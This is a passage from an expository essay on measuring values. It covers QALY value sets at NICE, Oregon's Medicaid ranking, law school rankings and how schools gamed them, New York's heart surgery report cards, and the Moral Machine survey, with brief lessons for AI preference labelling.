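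NICE's *EQ-5D-5L value set modular update* (2026) reports the same pattern in a reanalysis of 39 past decisions. The cost per QALY of cancer medicines fell by a median of 12%. For non-cancer medicines that improved quality of life without extending it, such as treatments for migraine, psoriasis and ulcerative colitis, it rose by a median of 59%, though that figure is based on only eleven results. NICE expects little effect on access, because these treatments' QALY gains are so small that a modest price cut can offset the change, but it acknowledges that people with some disabling conditions could lose out. Lamb (2026), in *NICE has updated how it values quality of life*, reports that the drug industry's trade association studied 71 appraisals and found that patients could lose access to some medicines. The association's members sell those medicines, but it and NICE agree on which kinds of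 treatment are at risk.

Interviewers ask people what they would give up for their own health, but NICE uses the answers to divide a budget among other people. OHE's *Seven reflections on the UK EQ-5D-5L value set* notes that when researchers ask directly how the health service should treat people at the end of life, many respondents put better quality of life ahead of longer survival. The new values instead shift priority towards longer survival.

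### Oregon's first list

The US state of Oregon had already tried to ration care by formula. In 1989 its legislature decided to extend Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, to everyone below the poverty line, and to pay for this by covering fewer treatments. To help a commission rank the treatments, doctors estimated what each one achieved, and about 1,000 residents rated states of health in a telephone survey. The commission then divided the cost of each treatment by its benefit, which was the gain in quality of life multiplied by the years it lasted. Treatments with the lowest cost per unit of benefit went to the top of the list.

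The computer produced a draft list of about 1,600 entries in May 1990. The physician David Hadorn described it the following year in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*. Capping a tooth cost $38 and improved quality of life by 0.08 for four years. Surgery for an ectopic pregnancy, which can kill the woman, cost $4,015 and improved quality of life by 0.71 for 48 years. Both came to just under $120 per quality-adjusted year, and capping a tooth ranked one place higher. Splints for a painful jaw joint also ranked just above surgery for appendicitis.

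The arithmetic made sense on its own terms. The state could cap about 105 teeth for the price of one operation, and 105 small gains add up to roughly as much as one large one. A defender of the formula could say that critics were comparing one surgical patient with one dental patient and forgetting the other 104. Some of the cost and outcome data were poor, but Hadorn thought better data wouldn't have solved the problem, because people feel a duty to rescue someone whose life is in danger, no matter how many teeth could be capped instead. As in the Orme Dam study, the formula let enough of one good make up for any loss of another.

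The commission threw out the draft and sorted treatments into 17 categories, with those that prevent death and restore full health at the top. It ranked treatments within each category mainly by benefit, then moved items by hand when a position looked wrong. Cost had little influence on the resulting order. The 1991 list had 709 entries, and the legislature agreed to fund the first 587.

Oregon needed federal permission to run the plan, and in August 1992 the health secretary, Louis Sullivan, refused it. He argued that the ranking still relied partly on the telephone survey, and that respondents had valued the life of a person with a disability less than other lives, so using their answers could violate the Americans with Disabilities Act. The objection applies to QALYs generally. An operation that saves someone for twenty years of full health produces 20 QALYs, while one that saves someone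 for twenty years in a state valued at 0.6 produces 12. Oregon removed the survey values, the next administration approved the plan in 1993, and it began in 1994. Since 2010, federal law has barred Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people, from using a QALY threshold to decide what it covers.

### Patients or the public

Most of the Oregonians surveyed were imagining the health states they rated. People who live with a condition often rate it higher than people who imagine it. In a 2005 study, Jason Riis and colleagues gave 49 dialysis patients and 49 healthy people handheld computers that asked about their mood at random moments for a week. The two groups were about equally happy, but the healthy people had expected dialysis patients to be much less happy.

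Patients learn new ways of doing things and take up different goals, while healthy people tend to picture the loss and overlook the ordinary days that follow. Part of the gap between their ratings may also come from how people use the scale, since a patient who answers "good" may be comparing herself with sicker people on the same ward. People who have experienced the same condition can also differ in how they value it. Dylan Smith and colleagues (2006) found that people whose colostomies had been reversed valued life with a colostomy lower than people who still had one.

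The usual reason for asking the public rather than patients, given by Devlin and colleagues, is that taxpayers fund the health service and any of them may need it. The public also has less stake in any one disease. Critics reply that people shouldn't set the value of lives they know little about. But patients' high ratings can partly reflect lowered expectations, and a health service that took them at face value might do less for people because they had learned to cope. The two groups also overlap, since 52% of the English sample reported at least one health problem and a third had experienced serious illness themselves.

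When patients rate their health state higher than the public does, using their ratings raises the value of extending their lives but lowers the value of curing them. Suppose the public values a state at 0.5 and the people in it value it at 0.8. Keeping one of them alive in that state for ten more years is worth 5 QALYs by the public's values and 8 by the patients', while curing one of them for ten years is worth 5 by the public's values and 2 by the patients'. Using patient values therefore answers much of the objection to Oregon's plan but weakens the case for paying for cures. Sweden's drug reimbursement agency has preferred patient values, while NICE asks for the public's. An analyst can calculate results with both and report whether the decision depends on which is used, so that officials at least know when the choice matters. AI developers face a similar choice when they ask raters whether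 a chatbot's answer would hurt a group the raters don't belong to.

### Checks that AI developers could copy

AI developers could easily adopt several of these checks. *UK valuation of EQ-5D-5L* (2023) set out the plan for the 2026 set in advance, so outsiders could check whether the team followed it. Developers could likewise publish their plans before collecting preference labels. They could compare results by rater and by labelling firm, as health economists do by interviewer, and let raters withdraw answers they regret. To estimate how many raters aren't paying attention, they could also include some pairs in which one response is plainly worse, which the English study did not do.

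An audit needs the individual answers and the code, since the published averages looked reasonable. Public debate also helps, and Hernandez Alava and colleagues posted their full report online with referees' comments and their own replies. Complete independence is harder to get in a small field. The foundation that owns the EQ-5D paid for the expert advice to NICE and helped fund the new study, and Koonal Shah, an author of the rejected set, was one of the NICE staff who led the 2026 update. These checks mostly test whether people answered carefully and the analysts calculated correctly, and they can't show that giving up imaginary years is the right way to value health.

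The audit had consequences because NICE could refuse the data. It hadn't produced the England value set, it had older values it could use instead, and it could tell companies which values to use. The drawback of refusing was that NICE judged new medicines for seven more years by what people had preferred in the early 1990s. A company that collects preference labels to train its own chatbot both produces and uses the data, and usually no outside body can make it redo the work.

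## Law school rankings and hospital report cards: how measures change institutions

Unlike NICE, which could refuse a value set it distrusted, American law schools can't refuse the ranking that *U.S. News & World Report* has published every year since 1990. Sauder and Espeland (2007) report in *Fear of Falling* that 173 of the 181 deans of accredited schools signed a letter in 2005 condemning the ranking. Many deans still moved money, redefined jobs and changed whom they admitted to protect their schools' rank. Heart surgeons in New York came under similar pressure from 1990, when the state began to release death rates, and some of the changes that followed probably saved lives.

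### A dozen measures in one score

U.S. News ranks law schools by a composite score. In the method that Sauder and Espeland describe, its staff standardise the measures so that they can combine those in different units, such as test scores and numbers of library books. They then weight and add the standardised measures, and rescale the total so that the top school gets 100. Above the Law (2026), a legal news site, and TaxProf Blog (2026) list the current weights, which differ greatly from those of the early 2000s, when Espeland and Sauder did most of their research.

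| Category | Early 2000s | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reputation among academics, lawyers and judges | 40% | 25% |
| Selectivity: admission test scores, college grades, acceptance rate | 25% | 10% |
| Placement: graduates' jobs and results in the bar exam, which licenses lawyers | 20% | 58% |
| Resources: student-faculty ratio, library and, in the earlier formula, spending | 15% | 7% |

The weights are a poor guide to which measure matters most. In the earlier formula, a school's median score on the LSAT, the admission test, counted for 12.5%, but Klein and Hamilton calculated in 1998 that it explained 90% of the differences in rank. This is probably because schools whose students score well also tend to have strong reputations, more money and graduates who find good jobs.

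Ranks also make small differences look large, because most schools have similar scores. Suppose the two best schools score 100 and 96, while the schools in 40th to 45th place score 61.2, 61.1, 61.0, 60.9, 60.8 and 60.7. The second-best school could gain three points and still be second, but a gain of 0.6 would move the school in 45th place up to 40th and push five others down a place, though nothing about them had changed. In the years that Sauder and the sociologist Ryon Lancaster studied, about 68% of schools in the top 50 changed rank from one year to the next.

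Rounding the scores to whole numbers would give all six schools a 61 and tie them for 40th place. In another article, Above the Law (2026) counted nearly 30 ties in the top 100 and complained that they left applicants unable to tell schools apart. Ties may be more accurate, since the schools barely differ. But rounding would still separate schools with similar scores on either side of a cutoff. A school with a 60.4 would round to 60 and rank 46th.

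### How a rank makes itself true

"Rankings and Reactivity" (Espeland and Sauder, 2007) draws on 136 long interviews with law school administrators and professors, visits to seven schools, and admissions data. The interviewees came from about 70 of the roughly 200 accredited schools, at every level of the ranking. Espeland and Sauder chose many of them for variety and asked them to recommend others, so the interviews are better evidence of how a ranking changes schools than of how often it does. Most administrators disliked the ranking, though the researchers also sought out the few who favoured it.

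Espeland and Sauder attribute the changes to two mechanisms, self-fulfilling prophecy and commensuration. A self-fulfilling prophecy starts when people treat an accidental difference in rank as a real difference in quality, and their response makes the difference real. This can happen through applicants' choices, reputation surveys, university funding, and schools' efforts to match the formula.

In a 2006 study, Sauder and Lancaster estimated how rankings affect applicants. They compared each school with itself in other years, so a lasting advantage such as a good location couldn't explain the results. Within the top 50, rising one place led to about 19 more applications and raised the yield, the share of admitted applicants who enrolled, by about 0.2 percentage points. After the University of Wisconsin fell from 23rd to 43rd, its applications dropped by nearly 20%, compared with an average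 drop of 9% for schools in the top 50.

Administrators feared a vicious cycle in which a lower rank drives away strong applicants and their absence lowers the rank again. Sauder and Lancaster found such a loop, but their estimates imply that it is too weak for a chance drop alone to keep a school sliding. A fall of ten places would cut the share of applicants with LSAT scores above 160 by about 1.3 percentage points, which would lower the school's rank by less than one more place the next year.

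Other researchers disagree about how closely applicants follow the ranking. In *Who Responds to U.S. News & World Report's Law School Rankings?*, Stake and Alexeev (2015) point out that applicants may have consulted schools' tables showing applicants' chances of admission, which probably correlate with rank. But they also found that a school's median LSAT score tended to rise after its U.S. News score did. By contrast, the law professors Brian Frye and Christopher Ryan, in *The Decline & Fall of the U.S. News Rankings*, found that changes in a school's official rank had little or no relation to its popularity the following year. According to Lat's *Make Law School Rankings Great Again*, they used a decade of data to rank schools by where the students with the best grades and test scores enrolled.

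The results may differ partly because the studies cover different years. They also concern changes in rank, and applicants could ignore a move from 32nd to 36th while still caring a great deal whether a school is in the top ten. An analysis of all law school applications from 1989 to 2017, summarised in Credit Slips' *Law School Rankings* (2022), supports this. Applicants clearly preferred Harvard, Stanford and Yale, and had a weaker preference for the rest of the top 20. Further down, the researchers couldn't rule out that applicants liked neighbouring schools equally well.

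The reputation surveys are another way the ranking can reinforce itself. U.S. News asks a few academics at every school to rate all the others on a five-point scale, and nobody knows 180 law schools well. Espeland and Sauder argue that people who know little about a school fall back on its previous rank. An early study by Richard Schmalbeck found no sign of this, since reputations hardly moved after a change in rank. Stake and Alexeev had more data and found an "echo" of past scores, but mainly for schools that had never been in the top 40. For the 52 schools that had been, they found no significant effect with their preferred method, perhaps because academics already had firm opinions of them. Famous schools seem to keep their reputations whatever their rank. TaxProf Blog shows that in the 2025–26 edition of the ranking, Harvard tied for first in reputation among academics but was sixth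 overall, and Columbia tied for fourth but was tenth overall.

Even where past rankings affect reputation surveys, the effect is slow. Stake and Alexeev estimate that a school's overall score would have to rise by about 17 points to raise its academic reputation by 0.1 the following year. But if the surveys depend partly on old rankings, they add less independent information than their weight in the rankings suggests.

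Rankings also affect schools in a third way, through their funding. One dean told Sauder and Espeland that law professors call the ranking "hooey" until their school drops and the trustees ask why they should keep funding it. Some universities distributed funds based on how much the money might improve a school's rank. A school that falls by chance may therefore have less money to recover with, and one that rises can use its new rank to ask for more.

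Schools also come to resemble what the formula rewards. A school whose mission is to admit promising students with low test scores, or to send graduates into badly paid public service, loses points for carrying it out. One dean told each entering class to be proud that the school ranked in the bottom quarter, and said that rising out of it would be a worrying sign. Other deans felt pressure to compromise. When enough schools give in, they become more alike in the ways the formula ignores, and the formula starts to look like a fair description of a law school.

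These changes have left the hierarchy of law schools mostly intact. ABA Journal's *Jockeying for position by law schools predated US News rankings* reports that three law professors found little movement between its broad levels since the 1920s, and that schools competed for places long before the U.S. News rankings. This is a good reason not to blame U.S. News for the existence of elite law schools. It is weaker evidence against Espeland and Sauder, because a school can spend its money very differently and still end up in roughly the same place, especially if its rivals do the same.

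### What schools did about it

Espeland and Sauder's other mechanism, commensuration, changes how people think about schools before anyone applies or allocates money. Accreditation by the American Bar Association (ABA) had only separated law schools that met its standards from those that didn't, so administrators could say that every accredited school was a good one. A ranking of all schools puts half of them below the median, however good they are. It also makes schools with little in common compete, and one can fall because another improved. Admissions staff reported that applicants who used to ask whether a school would suit them now asked where it ranked.

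Law schools responded to the rankings by shifting money to glossy brochures for the academics and lawyers who filled out the reputation survey, and to scholarships for applicants whose LSAT scores would raise the school's median. These scholarships may go to students who could have paid, while applicants with lower scores and greater need borrow.

Staff also found that their work had changed. Admissions officers had less freedom to weigh a low test score against the rest of an application. Careers advisers had to track down former students to ask whether they had jobs, because a graduate who didn't reply could lower the school's employment figure. That left less time to help current students find work. Deans had to prepare explanations for alumni and trustees every spring, even when their school had fallen only slightly.

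Some schools improved their figures without improving what the figures were supposed to measure. They encouraged people with no realistic chance of admission to apply, since rejecting them made the school look more selective. Some schools moved people with low scores into part-time programmes while the formula ignored part-time students. Others gave their own unemployed graduates temporary jobs. A few lied, and in 2012 the ABA fined the University of Illinois $250,000 because its law school had reported false test scores and grades for years. Stake and Alexeev point out that echoes make such tricks more rewarding. A school could shrink its entering class for one year to raise its median LSAT score, attract better applicants with the higher rank, and then return to its usual size while keeping part of the gain.

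Having a single dominant ranking probably made these effects worse at law schools. Sauder and Espeland also interviewed 30 administrators at business schools, which several magazines rank by different methods. The administrators said that business schools also shifted resources and gamed the rankings, but that conflicting results made small changes in rank less important and outsiders more sceptical.

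### Value capture

A school that games the ranking knows it is manipulating a number, but C. Thi Nguyen is more concerned about people who stop seeing the difference between the number and what they care about. He calls this value capture. Someone with rich and subtle values enters a setting that offers a simplified version of them, usually as a number, and starts using that version instead of the original values to decide what to do. A person who buys a step counter to get healthier might lose sleep pacing the bedroom at midnight to reach ten thousand steps. Nguyen developed the idea in a 2024 paper, "Value Capture", and made it the subject of his book *The Score* (2026).

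He takes one of his examples, law school applicants, from Espeland and Sauder. Given a ranking, many applicants assume that the best school is the highest-ranked one that will admit them. They would otherwise have to decide whether they most want good teaching, a particular kind of practice or a life near their family. An associate dean told Sauder and Espeland about unhappy students who had picked a top-ten school and "forgot all their other values that were operating".

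In *The Score*, Nguyen asks why scoring systems are so enjoyable in games but so deadening in institutions. Players adopt a game's goal for the pleasure of pursuing it, and can drop it when the game ends. A law school's rank has no such end point, and a magazine designed it to suit a very large readership. Nguyen objects that people who adopt a measure like this as their own goal let an institution that knows nothing about them decide what matters in their lives.

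Whether an action counts as value capture depends on the person's reasons for it. Imagine three deans who each raise their school's median LSAT score. One does it by moving weak students into a part-time programme. Another thinks the ranking is nonsense but pays for high scorers because the school would lose applicants and money if its rank fell. The third has come to believe that being a better school means having a higher rank. Only the third is a case of value capture. That dean would look for another ranking if U.S. News closed, while the other two could stop trying to raise the median.

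The letter of protest suggests that most deans resembled the second. As a professor, one dean had told colleagues to disregard the ranking, but after becoming dean felt there wasn't "any choice but to think in terms of the rankings". Other interviews sound more like capture. Students at lower-ranked schools described themselves as second-rate people, and professors who distrusted the formula were still devastated when their school dropped. The professors also had practical reasons to be upset, since a drop can make it harder to hire colleagues, and it is hard to tell from interviews how much of their distress came from capture and how much from these practical concerns.

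Choosing a school by its rank can also be sensible. The legal scholar Russell Korobkin argued in 1998 that a ranking helps strong students and good employers find each other even if it measures nothing else. If employers recruit at the top 20 schools, a student who wants those jobs should go to one of them. In a survey cited by Sauder and Espeland, 72% of 221 law firm representatives said rankings had affected their view of law schools, and the legal commentator David Lat makes much the same point in Bloomberg Government's *Say Goodbye to the Era of Never Changing Law School Rankings*. But Stake and Alexeev found no evidence that starting salaries or employment rates responded to changes in rank. Korobkin's argument therefore supports choosing a top school over an obscure one, but gives students little reason to give up a better-suited school for one ranked four places higher.

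### The walkout of 2022

In November 2022 Yale Law School announced that it would stop sending data to U.S. News, which had ranked it first in every annual edition. Harvard did the same that day, and about forty schools had joined them by early 2023. Yale's dean, Heather Gerken, objected that the formula treated graduates on school-funded public-interest fellowships as practically unemployed. She also complained that it pushed schools to award scholarships for test scores instead of financial need.

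Dental schools had defeated a U.S. News ranking years earlier by refusing to supply information. Law schools were in a weaker position, because the ABA requires them to publish much of what the magazine needs. When some law schools withheld their figures in the 1990s, U.S. News filled the gaps with its own estimates, usually low enough to hurt the school. This time it kept ranking every law school, using mainly public data and its own reputation surveys.

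The boycott changed the ranking's formula. The 2023 edition dropped spending per student, cut the weight of reputation and test scores, and gave much more weight to jobs and bar exam results. According to TaxProf Blog (2026), schools now get full credit for graduates in further study, and for those in full-time, long-term fellowships the school funds if the role requires a law degree or a bar licence. The boycott won much of what Yale had asked for, but it didn't get any school removed from the ranking.

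The new formula reordered schools that had hardly changed. Tobin (2024), in *The Silly U.S. News Law School Rankings*, mocked the idea that schools had become significantly better or worse overnight because U.S. News had waved "a statistical wand". Ranks still change a lot, even though the magazine now averages two years of employment results. ABA Journal's *Stanford tops latest US News law school rankings* reports that two schools rose 22 places in 2026 and another fell 15. Yale fell to second for the first time.

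There is little evidence yet on whether schools behave differently. Most still cooperate with U.S. News. Of 198 accredited schools, 157 answered its latest survey, which FindLaw describes as a chance to confirm or correct the data. The formula now gives schools less reason to pay for a slightly higher median LSAT score. But Stake and Alexeev found that bar exam results vary with the LSAT scores of the students a school admits, and bar results now count for 25% of the formula. A school can still raise its rank by turning away applicants who seem likely to fail, which may be easier than teaching them better. The formula also gives credit for fellowships. A rich school can pay graduates to work for a legal aid office that couldn't otherwise afford them, or it can create posts mainly to keep people out of the unemployment figures. To tell which is happening, a researcher would need to know how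 many fellows wanted the job and what they did next.

### New York's surgeons

New York's health department collected data on heart surgery because the commissioner had noticed large differences between hospitals' death rates. According to Mount Sinai, a New York hospital group, the department gave the first results to *The New York Times* in 1990 with the hospitals identified by number instead of name. The names came out the next day. After a lawsuit under the freedom of information law, the figures for individual surgeons became public too.

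A raw death rate would make a surgeon who takes sicker patients look worse, so the state adjusts for risk. A statistical model estimates each patient's chance of death from age, heart function and other conditions, and the sum of these chances is the surgeon's expected number of deaths. The state then divides the actual deaths by the expected deaths and multiplies the result by the state's average death rate. If four of a surgeon's patients die, the expected number is five, and the state average is 3%, the surgeon's risk-adjusted rate is 2.4%.

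Edward Hannan and colleagues reported in 1994 that the risk-adjusted death rate for bypass surgery in New York fell from 4.17% to 2.45% between 1989 and 1992. Part of this drop may have come from changes in how hospitals recorded patients' conditions. Hospitals supply the information about risk, and a patient with more recorded conditions has a higher expected chance of death. In 1995 Jesse Green and Neil Wintfeld showed that the share of bypass patients recorded as having chronic lung disease had risen from 6.9% to 17.4% in about two years. Doctors may have overlooked the condition before, or they may have begun to record it too freely. In either case, the added diagnoses would lower the adjusted rate even if no more patients survived.

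Unadjusted deaths avoid this problem. Researchers at Duke University used national Medicare records, which cover mainly older people, and found that deaths after bypass surgery fell by 33% in New York between 1987 and 1992, compared with 19% nationwide. New York would probably have improved anyway, given the national decline, but not by as much. California Healthline's *CARDIAC CARE* reports that the team found no sign of reduced access to surgery.

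Patients didn't bring this about by choosing better surgeons. Jha and Epstein studied the reports from 1989 to 2002 and found that good or bad results had no effect on a hospital's share of patients, according to MDedge. But surgeons with poor results were more likely to stop practising. Hospitals also used the data to find problems. At St Peter's Hospital in Albany, 11 of 42 emergency bypass patients died in 1992. The surgeons concluded that they were operating before these patients were stable, and changed how they prepared them. The next year, none of their 54 emergency bypass patients died.

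### Patients whom surgeons turned away

The reports count only patients who have the operation, so surgeons can improve their figures by refusing the sickest patients. Suppose a surgeon sees 100 people. Ninety have a 1% chance of dying in surgery. The other ten have a 20% chance of dying with surgery and a 40% chance without it. If the surgeon operates on everyone, about 2.9 people die and the reported death rate is 2.9%. If the surgeon refuses the ten sickest, the reported rate falls to 1%, but about 4.9 of the 100 people die.

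Perfect risk adjustment would remove the temptation, because the model would expect 2.9 deaths in the first case and only 0.9 in the second. Surgeons who don't trust the model to capture how ill a patient is still have a reason to refuse. In a 2005 survey, 79% of New York's angioplasty specialists said that public reporting had sometimes influenced their decision whether to treat a critically ill patient. (Angioplasty opens a blocked artery with a balloon, and New York publishes death rates for it as well.)

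Evidence of what doctors did is more mixed. Cleveland Clinic in Ohio reported an influx of high-risk heart patients from New York, but the number rose only from 61 to 96 between 1989 and 1993, according to HealthLeaders, which quotes a researcher calling the evidence of discrimination "very limited". However, David Dranove and colleagues (2003) compared older heart attack patients in New York and Pennsylvania, which also had report cards, with those in other states. They included patients who never had surgery, and found that bypass operations shifted towards healthier patients and that sicker patients ended up with worse outcomes and higher costs.

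Studies of angioplasty consistently find that doctors in states with public reporting treat fewer of the sickest patients, but findings on whether more patients die as a result are mixed. Karen Joynt and colleagues (2012) found that 37.7% of older heart attack patients had the procedure in states with reporting, compared with 42.7% elsewhere. The Incidental Economist's *The unintended consequences of public reporting of mortality outcomes* stresses that the same study found no difference in overall mortality. Some of the patients doctors turned away may have been too ill to benefit. Overall mortality can also stay the same when a small group is harmed, if other patients do better.

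The Duke and Dranove results conflict less than they seem to, because Duke's death figures cover people who had surgery, while Dranove's cover everyone with a heart attack. It seems most likely that surgery became safer while some people who needed it were refused, though the extent of the refusals remains uncertain.

### When a measure is supposed to change people

New York published death rates to change what hospitals did, so reactivity can't be a fault in itself. We also can't judge reactivity only by what the publisher intended. U.S. News set out to inform applicants, but a few deans credited it with making law schools produce better information and answer for their results.

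A more useful test is whether doing the job better is the easiest way to improve the number. At St Peter's, surgeons looked for the cause of the deaths and addressed it. Elsewhere, the same published rates may have led surgeons to refuse patients. For law schools, better teaching was usually a slow and uncertain way to rise in the rankings, partly because the formula didn't measure teaching directly. Offering scholarships to applicants with high LSAT scores raised a school's median score within a year.

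Whether everyone can improve at once also matters. If every hospital copies St Peter's, fewer people die. But law schools can't all move up a ranking, so if each one spends another million dollars on brochures, the money is wasted. The same limit applies to any ranking, including an AI leaderboard. Competition can still do good if schools compete by offering something students need, such as more help finding work after they graduate.

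To tell whether a change is an improvement, researchers need evidence beyond the measure people are reacting to. Dranove and colleagues had such evidence in the records of heart attack patients who did not have surgery. Law schools have no equivalent, because people don't agree on what makes a good lawyer well enough to count good ones. It is therefore hard to show whether the ranking has made legal education better or, as most deans believe, worse.

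In 2006, New York's health department stopped counting angioplasty patients in cardiogenic shock, whose hearts cannot pump enough blood, in its published rates because it feared that doctors were refusing to treat them. Medical Xpress (2016) reports that mortality then fell, and that the researchers took this as a sign that doctors' behaviour had changed. However, readers can no longer tell from the published rates which hospitals are worst at treating these patients.

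## The Moral Machine: forced choices between lives

In June 2016 researchers at the MIT Media Lab and several universities launched the Moral Machine, a website about a self-driving car whose brakes have failed. Visitors saw two pictures. In one the car stayed on course and killed one group, and in the other it swerved and killed another. The site asked "What should the self-driving car do?", and visitors clicked on the outcome they preferred. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports that by December 2017 about 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories had made 39.61 million decisions. The team released the data publicly, and AI researchers still use them.

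A program generated the dilemmas by filling each group with one to five characters from a cast of 20, which included a baby in a stroller, an executive, a homeless person, a criminal, a dog and a cat. Dilemmas came in sessions of 13. One was entirely random, and the other twelve tested six attributes, with two dilemmas for each: gender, age, fitness, social status, species and the number of characters. The program also varied at random which group would survive if the car did nothing, whether one group was inside the car, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. There were about 26 million possible dilemmas, so hardly anyone saw the same one twice.

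The participants were volunteers who found the site online. Most were men in their twenties or thirties who had been to college. Of the roughly 586,000 who gave demographic details, 27% were women.

### How conjoint analysis works

Awad and colleagues wanted to know how much each attribute mattered when many varied at once, so they used conjoint analysis. Market researchers use this method to estimate, for example, how much phone buyers care about price and battery life. People choose between whole packages of attributes, and the analyst infers their trade-offs from those choices instead of asking people to state them, as the planners in the Orme Dam study had done.

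The method depends on random variation. If young pedestrians usually had a green light and elderly ones usually jaywalked, a preference for law-abiding pedestrians would look like a preference for the young. Because the program set the other attributes at random, the young and elderly groups were equally likely to be crossing legally and equally likely to be in the car's path.

The analyst then takes all the dilemmas about age and subtracts the share in which people spared the older group from the share in which they spared the younger one. The difference is called the average marginal component effect, and for age it was 0.49. One group survives in every dilemma, so the two shares add up to 100%, and people therefore spared the younger group about 74.5% of the time and the older group about 25.5%. If everyone had ignored age, each group would have survived half the time and the effect would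 have been zero.

The three strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. People also favoured pedestrians who crossed legally and characters of higher status. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (bin Ahmad and Takemoto, 2025) rounds the effects for human respondents to 0.6 for species, 0.3 for social status, 0.2 for fitness and 0.1 for gender (favouring women). People also had weak preferences for sparing pedestrians over passengers and for staying on course.

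Awad and colleagues then calculated the nine effects separately for the 130 countries with at least 100 participants, and grouped countries with similar results into three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe, the Eastern cluster includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern cluster consists of Latin America, France and some territories with French influence. The preference for the young was weakest in the Eastern cluster and strongest in the Southern, where the preference for humans over pets was also weaker. The preference for high-status characters was stronger in countries with more economic inequality.

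These comparisons are relative, which makes them easy to misread. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) uses country scores rescaled so that the country with the weakest preference gets a 0 and the one with the strongest gets a 1. Japan has the weakest preference for saving more people, so it gets a 0, but its effect before rescaling was 0.374, which means Japanese participants spared the larger group about 69% of the time.

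### What the average hides

Very different populations could produce an effect of about 0.5 for age, which means sparing the young 75% of the time. Half of the participants might always spare the young, while the other half ignore age and so spare the young half the time. Or three-quarters might always spare the young and a quarter always spare the old. Or everyone might prefer the young but let another consideration, such as a red light, override this preference in a quarter of cases. A carmaker could satisfy everyone in the third population with a single rule, but not everyone in the second. A session contained only two dilemmas about age, too few to tell which kind of participant someone was.

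Awad and colleagues found that age, gender, income, education, politics and religion made little difference to the preferences of the 492,921 people who completed the demographic survey. None of these reversed the direction of a preference. Men and women both favoured sparing women, for example. But groups can have similar averages even if the people within each group disagree sharply.

The clicks also don't show anyone's reasons. One person might spare a child because the child has more years left, and another because adults have a duty to protect children. The first reason also favours a woman of 30 over a woman of 50, while the second doesn't.

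Later research compresses the data further. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026), a study of how groups could agree on policies, represents each country as a single voter with 24 numerical weights fitted to the choices of participants from that country. This voter approves or rejects policies on behalf of everyone in the country, including those who disagreed with the majority.

### The missing option

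The Moral Machine used forced choice, so participants had to pick one of two options and could not answer "neither" or "it shouldn't matter". Someone who thinks that a car should never select its victims by sex or age had no way to record that objection. They could leave the site, but they weren't asked why. They could click at random, but then their answers looked like those of someone who didn't care who died. If they always let the car drive straight on, this counted as a preference for inaction. If they reluctantly picked the outcome that seemed less bad, this counted as a preference for, say, women over men. The interviewers in the Alaska oil spill survey, by contrast, wrote down such protests.

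Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, tested how much forcing a choice affects the answers. They surveyed 2,352 people in the United States and Britain about one attribute at a time, for example whether cars should kill elderly people to save children or the reverse. A randomly chosen half of the sample could also answer that the car should treat both groups equally. Without this option, 87.7% chose to save women over men, but when it was offered, 97.9% chose to treat men and women equally. About 80% chose to treat children and the elderly equally. Equal treatment was the most common answer to every question except whether to save more people over fewer.

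The 87.7% also shows how a forced choice can make a slight preference look strong. In the Moral Machine, an effect of 0.1 means that people spared the women only about 55% of the time, because they were also weighing things like traffic signals. When gender was the only difference mentioned, people who barely cared about it had no other basis for choosing.

In their reply to Bigman and Gray, Awad and colleagues objected that the third option sounded more attractive because, unlike the first two, it didn't mention killing. They pointed out that an equally accurate version would have the car "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". Bigman and Gray had anticipated part of this objection. In a second study, they described the third option as deciding whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features, and 92.6% still wanted cars to ignore gender and 84.7% to ignore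 status. But on half of the questions, the new wording lowered support for equal treatment by 16 to 27 percentage points compared with the first study, and a small majority now preferred to spare law-abiding people.

Awad and colleagues also had unpublished data from sliders that users could adjust after the dilemmas. There was one slider for each attribute, and users could put it in the middle to value both sides equally. At least one slider was moved by 585,531 users. The middle was the most common position for gender and fitness but not for age, where most users still leaned towards the young. Users had favoured high-status characters in the dilemmas, but on the social status slider they most often chose the middle.

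The sliders are weaker evidence on age than the number of users suggests, because each one started at a position estimated from the user's own forced choices, and people tend to stay near a starting point. The two teams agree on more than their exchange suggests. Both found that people don't want cars to consider gender, fitness or status. They disagree mainly about age, and Awad and colleagues accept that people may not have settled views for any method to find.

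An engineer also can't program a car from "treat them equally" alone. *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles* (Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman, 2025) points out that this instruction only rules out certain reasons for a decision. If a woman is in the car's path and swerving would kill a man, the car could choose at random, alternate from one crash to the next, or stay on course. All three rules ignore gender, but only the random choice gives both people the same chance in that crash. Paulo and colleagues offered people each of these rules as a third option. Most people preferred an impartial rule, and the most popular was staying on course, although earlier studies had suggested that people preferred a random choice.

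Matros, Bilen and Matros (2026) found strong support for randomness in a different dilemma, between saving one life and saving many. In three experiments, people favoured a rule that gave passengers and pedestrians a 50:50 chance of survival. This result is surprising because saving more lives was the one preference that persisted when Bigman and Gray offered a third option. It suggests that even this preference may depend on which alternatives researchers offer.

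### Volunteers, certainty and policy

Awad and colleagues acknowledge that their volunteers don't represent any country's population. When they reweighted the American answers to match the census on gender, age, income and education, only the weak preference between passengers and pedestrians changed direction or rank. But reweighting can't correct for differences the researchers didn't measure, and people who enjoy a game about fatal crashes may think differently from others of the same age and income.

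The dilemmas were also unrealistically certain. Every participant knew who the characters were and that one group would die. A real car might estimate a 70% chance that a shape is a child and a 30% chance that swerving will kill its passenger. Someone who would spare a child over an adult might not want a car to act on such a guess, and we can't tell from the data whether they would. Awad and colleagues call these assumptions "technologically unrealistic" but say they needed them to keep the project manageable.

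Critics have also complained that two-option dilemmas in a game are too far from real driving, but the main results seem to hold in more realistic settings. *Goodness behind a wheel* (Cecchini, Pflanzer and colleagues, 2026) describes virtual-reality studies in which people at the wheel also tended to save humans over animals, larger groups and younger people. The paper's own experiments, on ordinary traffic where no lives are at stake, suggest that the Moral Machine left out an important factor, the driver's character. Both ethicists and laypeople judged a driver's conduct largely by character. Rule-breaking and collisions affected their judgments less consistently.

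Even a perfect survey wouldn't establish what cars should do. In 2017 a German government commission proposed prohibiting any distinction between victims by personal features such as age. Bigman and Gray consider a version of the Moral Machine that made people choose between black and white pedestrians. The totals might have revealed a racial bias, but nobody would conclude that the public wants racist cars.

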